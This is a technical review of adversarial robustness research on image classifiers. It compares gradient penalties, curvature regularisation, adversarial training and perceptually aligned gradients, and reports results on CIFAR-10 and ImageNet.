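3. Dividing the second average by the first cancels *σ*² and leaves the share defined above.

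The result holds for any differentiable function, robust or not. It shows that being insensitive to off-manifold noise is equivalent to having a gradient along the manifold, but it does not explain why training should produce this property. For larger noise, the equivalence also depends on how strongly the manifold curves.

### The signal manifold

A gradient could lie entirely on the manifold and still highlight irrelevant pixels, since changing the grass behind a dog also gives a natural image. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The distractor consists of pixels whose distribution is the same for every class, such as the background when cats and dogs appear in the same settings. The signal is the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves only a distractor, and the signal manifold is the data that remains after the distractor is masked out.

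Their second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the exact distribution of images in each class and computes the class probabilities from it. When all classes are equally common, the gradient of its log-probability for class *i* is

∇ log *p*(*i* | *x*) = ∇ log *p*(*x* | *i*) − sum over classes *j* of *p*(*j* | *x*) ∇ log *p*(*x* | *j*).

On the distractor's pixels, every class has the same density gradient *d*. The class probabilities add up to one, so the right-hand side is *d* − *d* = 0 there. The optimal classifier's output therefore doesn't depend on the distractor, and its gradient is non-zero only on the signal.

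Images off the manifold have zero probability density, so the optimal classifier is undefined there. Srinivas and colleagues avoid this problem by using a slightly noisy version of the data distribution, which gives every image a nonzero density.

### Measuring robustness on and off the manifold

To test whether trained networks behave like this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using four methods, each at many strengths: gradient-norm regularisation, a penalty on the response to noise, randomised smoothing and l2 adversarial training. They estimated the tangent space at every image using an autoencoder with a 128-dimensional code. They then added random on-manifold or off-manifold noise of a fixed length and measured the change in the output.

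Networks with little or no regularisation responded more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As regularisation increased, the off-manifold response fell steadily while the on-manifold response stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, the on-manifold response also fell, and so did accuracy. This is good evidence for the mechanism in the two-pixel example, where *b* vanishes under the weakest penalty and *a* shrinks only under a strong one.

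However, this test is easier to pass than the theorem's condition. Noise of a fixed length is spread over 128 directions on the estimated manifold but 2,944 off it, so each off-manifold direction receives much less. If a network responds equally to both kinds of small noise, about 96% of its gradient's squared length is still off the manifold. The on-manifold response must be 4.8 times as large as the off-manifold response for half of the squared length to lie on the manifold.

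The perceptual alignment score compares each network's input gradient with the density gradient ∇ log *p*(*x*), which points towards more probable images. The density gradient is estimated with a diffusion model as approximately (*D*(*x*) − *x*)/*σ*², where *D*(*x*) is the model's denoised version of an image *x* with noise level *σ*. LPIPS then measures the similarity of the two gradients, treated as images, by comparing their AlexNet activations. LPIPS scores match human judgements of similarity fairly well.

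On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with regularisation up to a moderate strength and then fell. It also rose with robustness on ImageNet and on a version reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, where it again fell for the most strongly regularised networks.

The density gradient is an imperfect measure for testing the signal hypothesis because it includes the background. If robust gradients highlighted only the signal, they should differ from the density gradient wherever an image has a distractor. The main CIFAR-10 comparison also used the sum of all ten score gradients, which can change without affecting any prediction. A second comparison gave the same pattern using a single class's gradient and a class-conditional diffusion model.

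In a smaller experiment that tested the signal directly, Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

Privacy research provides similar evidence. Model inversion attacks use a network's gradients to reconstruct private training images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that the gradients in these attacks generally had more recognisable structure in more robust networks, and suggested the manifold account as a possible reason.

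### Three regimes of robustness

From the CIFAR-10 results, Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes, which follow one another as the regularisation gets stronger.

| Regime | Off-manifold response | On-manifold response | Accuracy | Similarity to the density gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | high | high | high | low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | low | high | high | highest |
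| Excessive robustness | low | low | drops sharply | lower again |

More robustness therefore does not always improve accuracy or make gradients more readable. A classifier has to respond to some on-manifold changes, such as those that turn a cat into a dog. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that training should not aim for more robustness than the Bayes-optimal classifier has, and they criticise benchmarks that treat on-manifold and off-manifold robustness alike. Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs, so in practice the boundary between the second and third regimes is where accuracy starts to fall.

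### Theorems and hypotheses

Neither theorem is about networks that people actually train. Two hypotheses link the theorems to those networks: that robust networks are insensitive to changes off the signal manifold, and that people find gradients meaningful exactly when they lie on it. Srinivas and colleagues support the first hypothesis by splitting the gradient penalty into two parts, as in the two-pixel example, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation. Their argument relies on a network being able to reduce its off-manifold slope without affecting its behaviour on the manifold, which may not be possible when weights are shared. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) nevertheless describes the gradients of robust networks as "forced" to lie approximately in the tangent space.

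Each attack in adversarial training explores only one direction. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) argues that PGD training strongly suppresses the network's response in that direction and can push sensitivity into others. Roth and colleagues' measurements suggest that this shift does not usually occur on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training generally lowered the network's singular values.

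The theorem on Bayes-optimal classifiers assumes that every class's density gradient is tangent to one data manifold. This assumption fails if the classes lie on separate sheets. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues studied an artificial data set in 500 dimensions, in which one class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. The most robust classifier has gradients that point straight from one sphere to the other, perpendicular to the data at every point. Adversarial training moved the gradient away from the tangent space, raising its average cosine with that perpendicular direction from 0.66 to 0.85. After training, at least 72% of the gradient's squared length was off the manifold.

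Classes can also share a manifold. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues point out that chest X-rays of healthy and ill patients probably do, because lung disease varies continuously in severity. It is less obvious that photographs of cats and trucks do. They also cite earlier work on such spheres, which found that even networks with extremely low error rates misclassify some regions of the spheres themselves. Insensitivity off the manifold does not protect against those errors.

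One limitation of the signal manifold is that many problems have no distractor. In MNIST, the whole digit helps to predict the class and the background is black. In a large, varied dataset such as ImageNet, the background often hints at the class. Srinivas and colleagues concede that the signal is then the entire image, and that even the Bayes-optimal gradient need not highlight an object. The blue sky that a robust classifier associated with horses would count as signal under their definition. The ImageNet results therefore support a link between robustness and natural-looking gradients, but they cannot show that the gradients highlight what matters to a person.

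### Networks whose gradients are parallel to the image

Recent work on Jacobian alignment supports the mechanism behind the manifold account but not the manifold's role in it. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) call a network normal-aligned if, at each training image *x*, the gradient of every class's score is a multiple of *x*. They use this to describe networks that learn where the manifold picture does not apply, because there are too few training images or the data are discrete.

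The argument resembles the one for the slope *b*. Near a training image, a ReLU network's scores are *Jx* plus a constant vector, where *J* is the Jacobian. Any part of *J* perpendicular to *x* adds nothing to the scores at *x*, so removing it does not lower the training loss. But if the size of *J* is limited, removing that part leaves more room for the parts that do lower the loss. Walker and colleagues prove that under such a limit the loss is lowest for a normal-aligned network, if the network can change its loss on each image independently. They also prove that normal alignment gives the largest possible distance to the boundary of the local linear model for a fixed cap on the constant terms relative to the gradients, which is needed because a constant classifier would otherwise maximize that distance.

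A normal-aligned network works like a set of stored templates. One construction gives each training image a hidden unit that responds only to that image. If the image's cosine similarity to its closest match among the other images is 0.5, the unit outputs 0.25. At a similarity of 0.9, it outputs 0.05, and the next layer needs weights five times as large. Dense data therefore make the solution harder to learn, and in an experiment on 2,000 MNIST digits, stronger data augmentation did reduce the alignment. The manifold account requires dense data, so the two theories apply to different situations.

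An input gradient parallel to the image is a scaled copy of it. People would recognise it easily, but it would not show them what separates one class from another. *DeepDefense* (2025) trains networks towards this goal, mainly to make them robust to perturbations perpendicular to the image. To first order, a network that fully achieved this alignment would respond only to scaling the whole image up or down.

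Ordinary adversarial training does not seem to produce this alignment, as the cosine of 0.04 on 3s and 5s suggests. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with a penalty on the size of the Jacobian. The network's alignment and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 both rose, while weight decay alone produced little alignment and declining robustness. In a separate MNIST experiment, a form of adversarial training did not increase alignment, but this method perturbed the images with noise scaled to the training accuracy, so the result is little evidence about PGD.

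## Is a small input gradient enough for robustness?

If adversarial training works only by penalising the loss gradient, then penalising the gradient at unperturbed images, without running an attack, should produce an equally robust network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10, but only for perturbations about a sixth of the usual size. At the usual sizes, gradient penalties produced much less robust networks than adversarial training until 2024, when an experiment on ImageNet closed most of the gap.

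### A flat point beside a steep slope

A gradient describes a function only in the immediate neighbourhood of one point. Take an image with a single pixel, let *t* be the change to that pixel, and suppose that the logit margin is

*m*(*t*) = 1 − 100 × max(0, |*t*| − 0.01).

A classifier can have a zero input gradient at an image and still be fragile there. For example, its margin might be 1 at the image, stay at 1 for changes of up to 0.01, and then fall with a slope of 100. The gradient at the image is zero, so no gradient penalty could reduce it further, yet the margin reaches zero at 0.02, well inside the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). By contrast, a margin of 1 − 20*t*, where *t* is the size of the change, has a gradient of length 20 at the image but is still 0.37 at the edge of the budget, so a classifier with this margin is robust within the budget.

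A ReLU network can compute the first function with two hidden units. An attack that starts at the image itself has no direction to follow. A random start helps on this function because it lands on the slope about two-thirds of the time. With thousands of pixels, however, the steep regions can be too narrow to hit by chance, as Goodfellow showed for CLEVER.

Finlay and Oberman turn this into a condition for robustness. Let *ω*(*ε*) be the largest drop in the margin within distance *ε* that the linear approximation at the image fails to predict. No perturbation of size *ε* can then change the answer if

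margin > *ε* × (dual norm of the margin's gradient) + *ω*(*ε*).

The right-hand side is 0 + 2.14 for the first function, far more than the margin of 1, and 0.63 + 0 for the second. A gradient penalty shrinks the first term but does not directly reduce the second term.

### Early penalties at the usual attack size

Finlay and Oberman noted in 2019 that no input-gradient penalty had yet been competitive with multi-step adversarial training. Double backpropagation was also too slow for large networks, so they replaced the exact penalty with a finite difference:

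‖∇*L*(*x*)‖² ≈ ( [ *L*(*x* + *hd*) − *L*(*x*) ] / *h* )²,

where *d* is a step direction of length one along the gradient and *h* is 0.01. For l-infinity attacks they built *d* from the signs of the gradient instead. Because the formula uses the loss a short distance away from the image, it also penalises part of the error that *ω* measures.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under the best of several l-infinity attacks, as percentages of images classified correctly.

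| Training method | Unperturbed | 2/255 | 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman's method is nearly as competitive as they claim at 2/255, but at 8/255 its accuracy is 13 percentage points lower than that of the network trained at 8/255. The network trained at 2/255 is more accurate than their method on all three measures, though it took twice as long to train. On ImageNet, penalizing the l2 norm of the input gradient raised top-five accuracy from 10% to 47% at 2/255, but only from 1% to 4% at 8/255.

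### Penalising curvature

For a smooth loss, the error of the linear approximation comes from curvature. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured how adversarial training changes this curvature. They trained ordinary ResNet-18 networks for a few more epochs (passes through the data) on adversarial examples and compared the Hessian before and after. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the pixels, and its eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. The extra training greatly reduced the largest eigenvalues on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

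After the extra training, a one-step attack was almost as effective as a 20-step attack, which is one sign that the loss surface had become straighter. At 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network classified 38.0% of images correctly under the one-step attack and 0.2% under the 20-step attack. With the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived a bound for the loss like the one that Weng and colleagues derived for the margin. If *g* is the l2 length of the loss gradient and *ν* the largest curvature, a perturbation of l2 size *r* raises an approximately quadratic loss by at most

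*gr* + *νr*²/2.

A perturbation can change the classifier's answer only if this upper bound on the rise in the loss is at least *c*, the rise needed to reach the decision boundary. The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between these two directions averaged 0.90 after the adversarial fine-tuning.

With *c* = 1, *g* = 5 and *ν* = 100, the smallest perturbation that could change the answer has size 0.10. Removing the gradient raises this to only 0.14, because the curvature term alone then reaches *c*. Reducing the curvature to 25 while keeping *g* = 5 raises it to 0.15. Beyond a certain point, shrinking the gradient improves robustness very little unless the curvature also falls.

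To test whether low curvature could produce robustness, they fine-tuned ordinary networks with the penalty

‖∇*L*(*x* + *hz*) − ∇*L*(*x*)‖²,

where *z* is the direction of a one-step attack, in which the loss tends to curve most. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached 36.3% robust accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. A wider network reached 41.4%, against 45.8%. A gradient-free attack succeeded less often than PGD on the wider network, so gradient masking probably does not explain the result.

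Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that reduced curvature drives the robustness of adversarially trained networks. However, low curvature of the cross-entropy is hard to separate from a short gradient. For two classes and a margin that changes linearly, the slope and curvature of the loss along any line satisfy

slope² = curvature × (1 − *p*)/*p*,

where *p* is the probability of the correct class. If the network gives the correct class a reasonable probability, a nearly straight loss must also be nearly flat. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, prove a more general version that holds up to the error of a local quadratic approximation. A curvature penalty therefore shortens the loss gradient as well, and its success is not evidence for low curvature alone.

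### Penalising both terms

Qin and colleagues penalised the two sources of danger separately. For any perturbation *δ* within the budget,

|*L*(*x* + *δ*) − *L*(*x*)| ≤ |*δ* · ∇*L*(*x*)| + *γ*,

where *γ* is the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere in the ball. Their method searches for the perturbation with the largest error, then penalises both that error and the change that the gradient predicts for the same perturbation. It still needs an inner search, but a shorter one than adversarial training.

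On ImageNet, with a 152-layer ResNet and a budget of 4/255, the method reached 47.0% robust accuracy with two search steps, while their adversarial training reached 39.7% with 30. The method trained in 7 hours, compared with 36 for adversarial training on the same hardware. They tested only 1,000 images, but the difference is too large to be chance. Without the gradient term, robust accuracy fell to 41.3% on ImageNet, and from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Making the loss more linear therefore gives most of the benefit by itself, and an explicit gradient penalty adds to it, particularly on ImageNet.

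Retraining with the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, this time with a smooth activation function and a better training schedule, gave 45.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack tested. Adversarial training gave 48.8% in the same conditions.

With perturbations of up to 16/255 on ImageNet, no method did well. Qin and colleagues' network scored 6.1% and adversarial training 6.3%. Perturbations that large can erase parts of objects or add faint new ones, so it is doubtful that the true class stays the same.

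### The sudden collapse of one-step training

Replacing PGD with a single fast-gradient-sign step reduces the compute needed for adversarial training, but it works only while the gradient at the image predicts well how the loss changes across the whole perturbation budget. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around the 23rd epoch, accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack dropped from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, left the network with a low loss at the points a single step reaches and a high loss elsewhere within the budget.

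Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the loss is to linear by computing the average cosine between its gradient at an image and its gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. This average, called gradient alignment, is one if the loss is linear. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch, so the gradient at the image became almost unrelated to gradients nearby.

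The collapse also happened in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise, so slight noise switched on many of its ReLUs. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that a random start mainly makes the average perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Earlier researchers had found that a random start delays the collapse, but attributed this to more varied perturbations. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped training before any collapse, the random start gave 45.6% robust accuracy. Without randomness, a step of 7/255 gave 45.4% and the full step of 8/255 gave 36.4%.

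The proposed remedy, GradAlign, adds one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. With it, one-step training reached 47.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, close to the 50.0% of ten-step PGD training, and did not collapse even at 32/255. Training took three times as long as plain one-step training. Without attacks in training, however, GradAlign hardly improved robustness. This makes sense because alignment doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so even a very steep linear score has perfect alignment.

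*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) proves under idealised assumptions that ordinary training with a larger learning rate leads to lower input curvature. The paper also measures how far an attack could turn the direction of a ResNet-50's gradient on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using a scale where two is a complete reversal. A large learning rate reduced the average from 0.61 to 0.10, while adversarial training reduced it only to 0.21. The right training settings may therefore lower curvature with almost no extra computation. But these figures describe only the gradient's direction, and the GradAlign result suggests that a steady direction gives little robust accuracy unless the gradient is also small.

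### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the plain penalty in 2024, using a modern vision transformer, and trained it on unperturbed images only. Their objective is

0.8 × *L* + 1.2 × (*ε*/*σ*) × ‖∇*L*‖₁,

where *ε* is 4/255 and *σ* = 0.225 converts the budget to the rescaled pixel values that the network receives. The first-order approximation of adversarial training gives the two terms equal weight. Here the penalty is one and a half times as strong relative to the loss.

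They trained an ordinary pretrained Swin-B for 100 epochs. For comparison, they also trained the same starting network with three-step PGD. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. Columns that state a perturbation budget show accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Unperturbed | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
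| Adversarial | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computing time per batch. Increasing the penalty's weight raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 1.5 percentage points. Results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were similar, with robust accuracy of 39.6% for the penalty and 42.1% for adversarial training. On unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, the penalised network was more accurate, at 77.7% against 69.8%.

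Gradient masking is an obvious concern with any method that shrinks gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks made almost no difference. They also tested the penalised network on adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network, which would avoid any masking in the penalised one. The penalised network classified 63.6% of them correctly, compared with about 54% under a direct PGD attack of the same strength, so its robustness appears to be real.

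The flat-then-steep example shows that a penalty at unperturbed images could have failed completely. It worked partly because it also reduced the curvature of the loss. At the unperturbed images, the l2 length of the loss gradient averaged 0.31 in both robust networks. The normalised curvature averaged 2.15 with the penalty and 2.17 with adversarial training, compared with roughly 10,000 in the ordinary network. Srinivas and colleagues had seen a weaker version of this effect on CIFAR-100.

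The two robust networks differ at points away from the unperturbed images. Along the path of an attack, the gradient and the curvature grow faster in the penalised network than in the other. For random perturbations within the budget, the penalised network also departs from linearity more than twice as much on average. It therefore has a mild form of the problem in the one-pixel example, which measurements at the unperturbed images alone do not reveal.

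### Why the activation function matters

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier penalties largely to ReLUs. They replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape. After brief fine-tuning, they trained each version with both methods. The table gives the percentages of ImageNet images classified correctly, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

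| Activation | Penalty, unperturbed | Penalty, attacked | Adversarial, unperturbed | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 | 59.3 | 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 | 30.6 | 60.6 | 33.4 |

A smooth activation raises robust accuracy by one or two percentage points with adversarial training and by more than 23 points with the gradient penalty.

A single unit shows where the difference comes from. A ReLU unit with input *x*, weight *w* and bias *b* has slope *w* when it is on and zero when it is off. A small change in *b* leaves this slope unchanged unless it happens to switch the unit, so the derivative of the slope with respect to *b* is zero almost everywhere. Gradient descent on the penalty therefore gets no signal that moving *b* could flatten the function. If the activation is softplus, ln(1 + e^*z*), the slope is instead

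*w* × *s*(*wx* + *b*),

where *s* rises smoothly from zero to one. The slope now depends on *b*, and gradient descent can use this dependence.

In a deep ReLU network, the training updates for the penalty likewise ignore how the weights affect which units are active. They can shrink the input gradient mainly by shrinking the active units' weights, which tends to shrink the differences between the class scores too. This may be why the ReLU network's accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 16.9%. Smoothness also makes the gradient at an image more informative about nearby inputs, because a unit's slope starts to change before the unit switches on or off.

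The collapse in accuracy also shows that the ReLU network failed to train at all, whereas a network with the flat-then-steep problem would be accurate on unperturbed images and fail only near them. A different training procedure might avoid this, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks crashed without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU network kept 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a finite-difference penalty, which compares the loss at two points and so can reflect a unit switching on or off between them. The experiment is good evidence that smooth activations make it much easier to train with the exact penalty, but it does not prove that ReLU networks cannot benefit from that penalty.

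*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that low-curvature activations also largely prevent robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robust accuracy on test images when adversarial training continues for too long.

### Small and large attacks

Whether a small gradient is enough depends on the size of the attack, *r*. In the quadratic bound on the loss, the gradient term, *gr*, is larger than the curvature term when *r* is below 2*g*/*ν*, and smaller when *r* is above it. A small gradient therefore provides most of the protection against small attacks, but low curvature becomes essential against large ones.

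Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison of penalties fits this pattern. They added each penalty to one-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy under 50-step PGD.

| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One step, no penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One step, gradient-length penalty | 46.7 | 13.6 |
| One step, curvature penalty | 47.3 | 25.4 |
| One step, GradAlign | 47.6 | 28.9 |
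| Ten steps, no penalty | 50.0 | 33.2 |

At 8/255, all three penalties prevented the collapse and gave nearly the same result. At 16/255, the gradient-length penalty became unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across five training runs, while the other two remained stable. On ImageNet, the plain penalty also fell further behind adversarial training as the budget grew, trailing by 0.4 percentage points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. However, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the adversarial network only for 4/255, and a network trained for a smaller budget might have had a larger lead at that budget.

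Neither term depends on what the gradient looks like as a picture, so a clean-looking gradient plays no part in this explanation.

The remaining 4.5 points could come from the greater curvature away from the images, or from something else in adversarial training, such as the perturbed images serving as extra training data. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reached 56.5%, slightly above adversarial training, when they applied the gradient penalty at adversarial examples instead of unperturbed images. But they started from a network that was already adversarially trained, so the test does not separate the two explanations. Qin and colleagues' method beat adversarial training on ImageNet, but their adversarial baseline was much weaker than the 56.1% of the later work, and they did not use AutoAttack.

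A decisive experiment would train one smooth network design at several perturbation budgets, from 1/255 to 16/255, and compute the classification loss only on unperturbed images. It would penalize both the input gradient and the linear approximation's error within the ball, with the second penalty strong enough to match the error in a network adversarially trained for the same budget. If the gap in AutoAttack accuracy between the two networks then disappeared at every budget, curvature away from the images would explain the gap. If a gap remained, adversarial training would have to contribute something besides small gradients and low curvature.

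## Do perceptually aligned gradients make a classifier robust?

People can recognise parts of the object in the input gradients of most robust classifiers, including those that Kaur and colleagues trained with random noise instead of attacks. If these perceptually aligned gradients cause robustness, then training a network to have them should make it robust, even without attacks or a penalty on gradient length. A network that acquires them in some other way should be no more robust if they are only a by-product of robust training. Aligned gradients and robustness may also have a common cause, in which case they would usually occur together, but a method could still change one without the other.

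Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, argue that robustness and recognisable adversarial perturbations have a common cause. In the first-order approximation of adversarial training, the ordinary loss places the decision boundary between the classes, and the gradient penalty smooths the classifier around the images. Helland and VanHoudnos argue that these two effects together are enough to make the perturbations recognisable. Their evidence consists of pictures they judged by eye, in which smoothness penalties that gave less robustness also gave less recognisable perturbations.

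### Training gradients towards chosen pictures

Early tests of whether aligned gradients cause robustness did not separate alignment from other influences. The method in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) trains a classifier until a second network can no longer distinguish its input gradients from natural images. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) trained networks to have small gradients that point in the same direction as those of an adversarially trained network. These networks became more robust than networks with only a penalty on the size of the Jacobian, so the direction of the gradients seems to have mattered. But the directions came from a network that was already robust, so they may have transferred other properties besides a recognisable appearance.

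Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided both problems. They trained on unperturbed images only and minimised

cross-entropy + *λ* × sum over classes *i* of [ 1 − cos( ∇*z*ᵢ(*x*), *g*ᵢ(*x*) ) ],

where *z*ᵢ is the score of class *i* and *g*ᵢ(*x*) a target direction. The cosine does not depend on the length of the score gradient. They tried four kinds of target:

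- *One image*: the direction from *x* to one arbitrary training image of class *i*.
- *Class mean*: the direction from *x* to the average training image of class *i*.
- *Nearest neighbour*: the direction from *x* to the most similar image in a sample from class *i*.
- *Diffusion*: the density gradient for class *i* minus the density gradient for all images, both from a diffusion model. By Bayes' rule, this difference is the gradient of the log-probability of class *i*.

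The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, as percentages of images classified correctly. The attacked columns use AutoAttack.

| Training | Unperturbed | l2, 0.5 | l-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One image | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Class mean | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
| Diffusion | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, l2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
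| Adversarial, l-infinity | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

All four targets made the network much more robust, which would not happen if perceptually aligned gradients were only a by-product of robustness. Raising *λ* made the gradients more recognisable and the network more robust. Ganz and colleagues also added their objective to adversarial training, which raised accuracy under the l2 attack from 60.8% to 61.7%. Without adversarial training, the objective lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 12 to 15 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

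The next table compares diffusion targets with l2 adversarial training on other datasets and networks. STL has larger photographs in ten classes, with only 5,000 training images, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. The attack is AutoAttack, with an l2 limit of 0.5 for the CIFAR and STL images.

| Images and network | Diffusion, unperturbed | Diffusion, attacked | Adversarial, unperturbed | Adversarial, attacked |
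|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 85.8 | 61.0 | 72.8 | 43.0 |
| STL, ResNet-18 | 74.8 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.9 | 29.3 | 58.1 | 30.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 57.4 | 25.2 | – | – |

The leads in the first two rows are large partly because adversarial training needs a lot of data and works poorly for vision transformers that start from random weights. The gains are smaller on datasets with more classes. Under the l2 attack, the CIFAR-10 ResNet kept 70% of its correct answers, compared with 44% for the Tiny ImageNet network. Under l-infinity attacks, the aligned networks classified 8.2% of images correctly on CIFAR-100 and 5.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

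### Gradients that follow edges

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got a larger effect on the full ImageNet with a simpler target. They noticed that the gradients of robust networks are strongest along the edges in an image, while those of ordinary networks are strongest in flat areas. They therefore trained a Swin-B transformer to align its score gradients with a map of edge strength, which is the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. At each step they drew the class at random, favouring classes to which the network gave a high probability.

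The last column of the table gives the correlation between log edge strength and the log of the saliency map, which shows the largest absolute derivative of the class score at each pixel.

| Training | Unperturbed (%) | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | −0.45 |
| Edge alignment | 76.8 | 35.0 | +0.61 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 51.6 | +0.56 |
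| Adversarial | 77.2 | 56.2 | +0.56 |

A network trained for edge alignment reached 62% of the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But the edge-trained network's saliency maps follow edges more closely than the adversarially trained network's, and its robust accuracy is still 21 percentage points lower. Edge alignment is therefore a poor guide to a network's robustness.

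A failed variant makes it harder to defend the claim that aligned gradients cause robustness. In this variant, a ResNet-50 was trained to align its saliency map, which ignores the signs of the derivatives, with the edges. The cosine similarity reached 0.96, compared with 0.74 for the successful version, which kept the signs. Yet the network classified only 2.8% of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 25.5% for the signed version. It had met the training objective with a gradient whose size follows the edges but whose sign flips rapidly from pixel to pixel, so its saliency maps looked like the image even though the network was not robust.

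### Did alignment also shorten the gradients?

Ganz and colleagues stress that they train the direction of the gradients "regardless of their norm". But robustness depends on the size of the margin relative to the norm of its gradient, and alignment can improve that ratio even if training doesn't penalize the norm.

The two-pixel classifier with slope *a* along the data and slope *b* across it shows how. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the cosine between the gradient and the first pixel's axis is 0.32, and the decision boundary is 0.32 away from the image (1, 0). An alignment objective can raise the cosine by shrinking *b* or by increasing *a*. If *a* rises to 9, the gradient becomes three times as long, but both the cosine and the distance rise to 0.95, because the margin has grown even more than the gradient. More generally, if a flat boundary lies at distance *D* from an image in the target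 direction, its nearest point is at

*D* × cosine between the target direction and the margin's gradient.

So if the boundary is flat and *D* stays the same, a better-aligned margin gradient means a larger distance to the boundary. This holds whether or not a person would recognise anything in the target.

Some of the targets also favour low curvature. If every class has one fixed representative *r*ᵢ, as with the one-image and class-mean targets, the scores

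*z*ᵢ(*x*) = −(*k*/2) × ‖*x* − *r*ᵢ‖²

match all the target directions exactly, for any positive *k*. The difference between two such scores is linear in *x*, so its gradient is the same at every image. Real networks only approximate these targets, and they have to fit the labels as well. Still, the objective pulls them towards a function with short margin gradients and no curvature in the margin, which is the combination that gradient and curvature penalties aim for.

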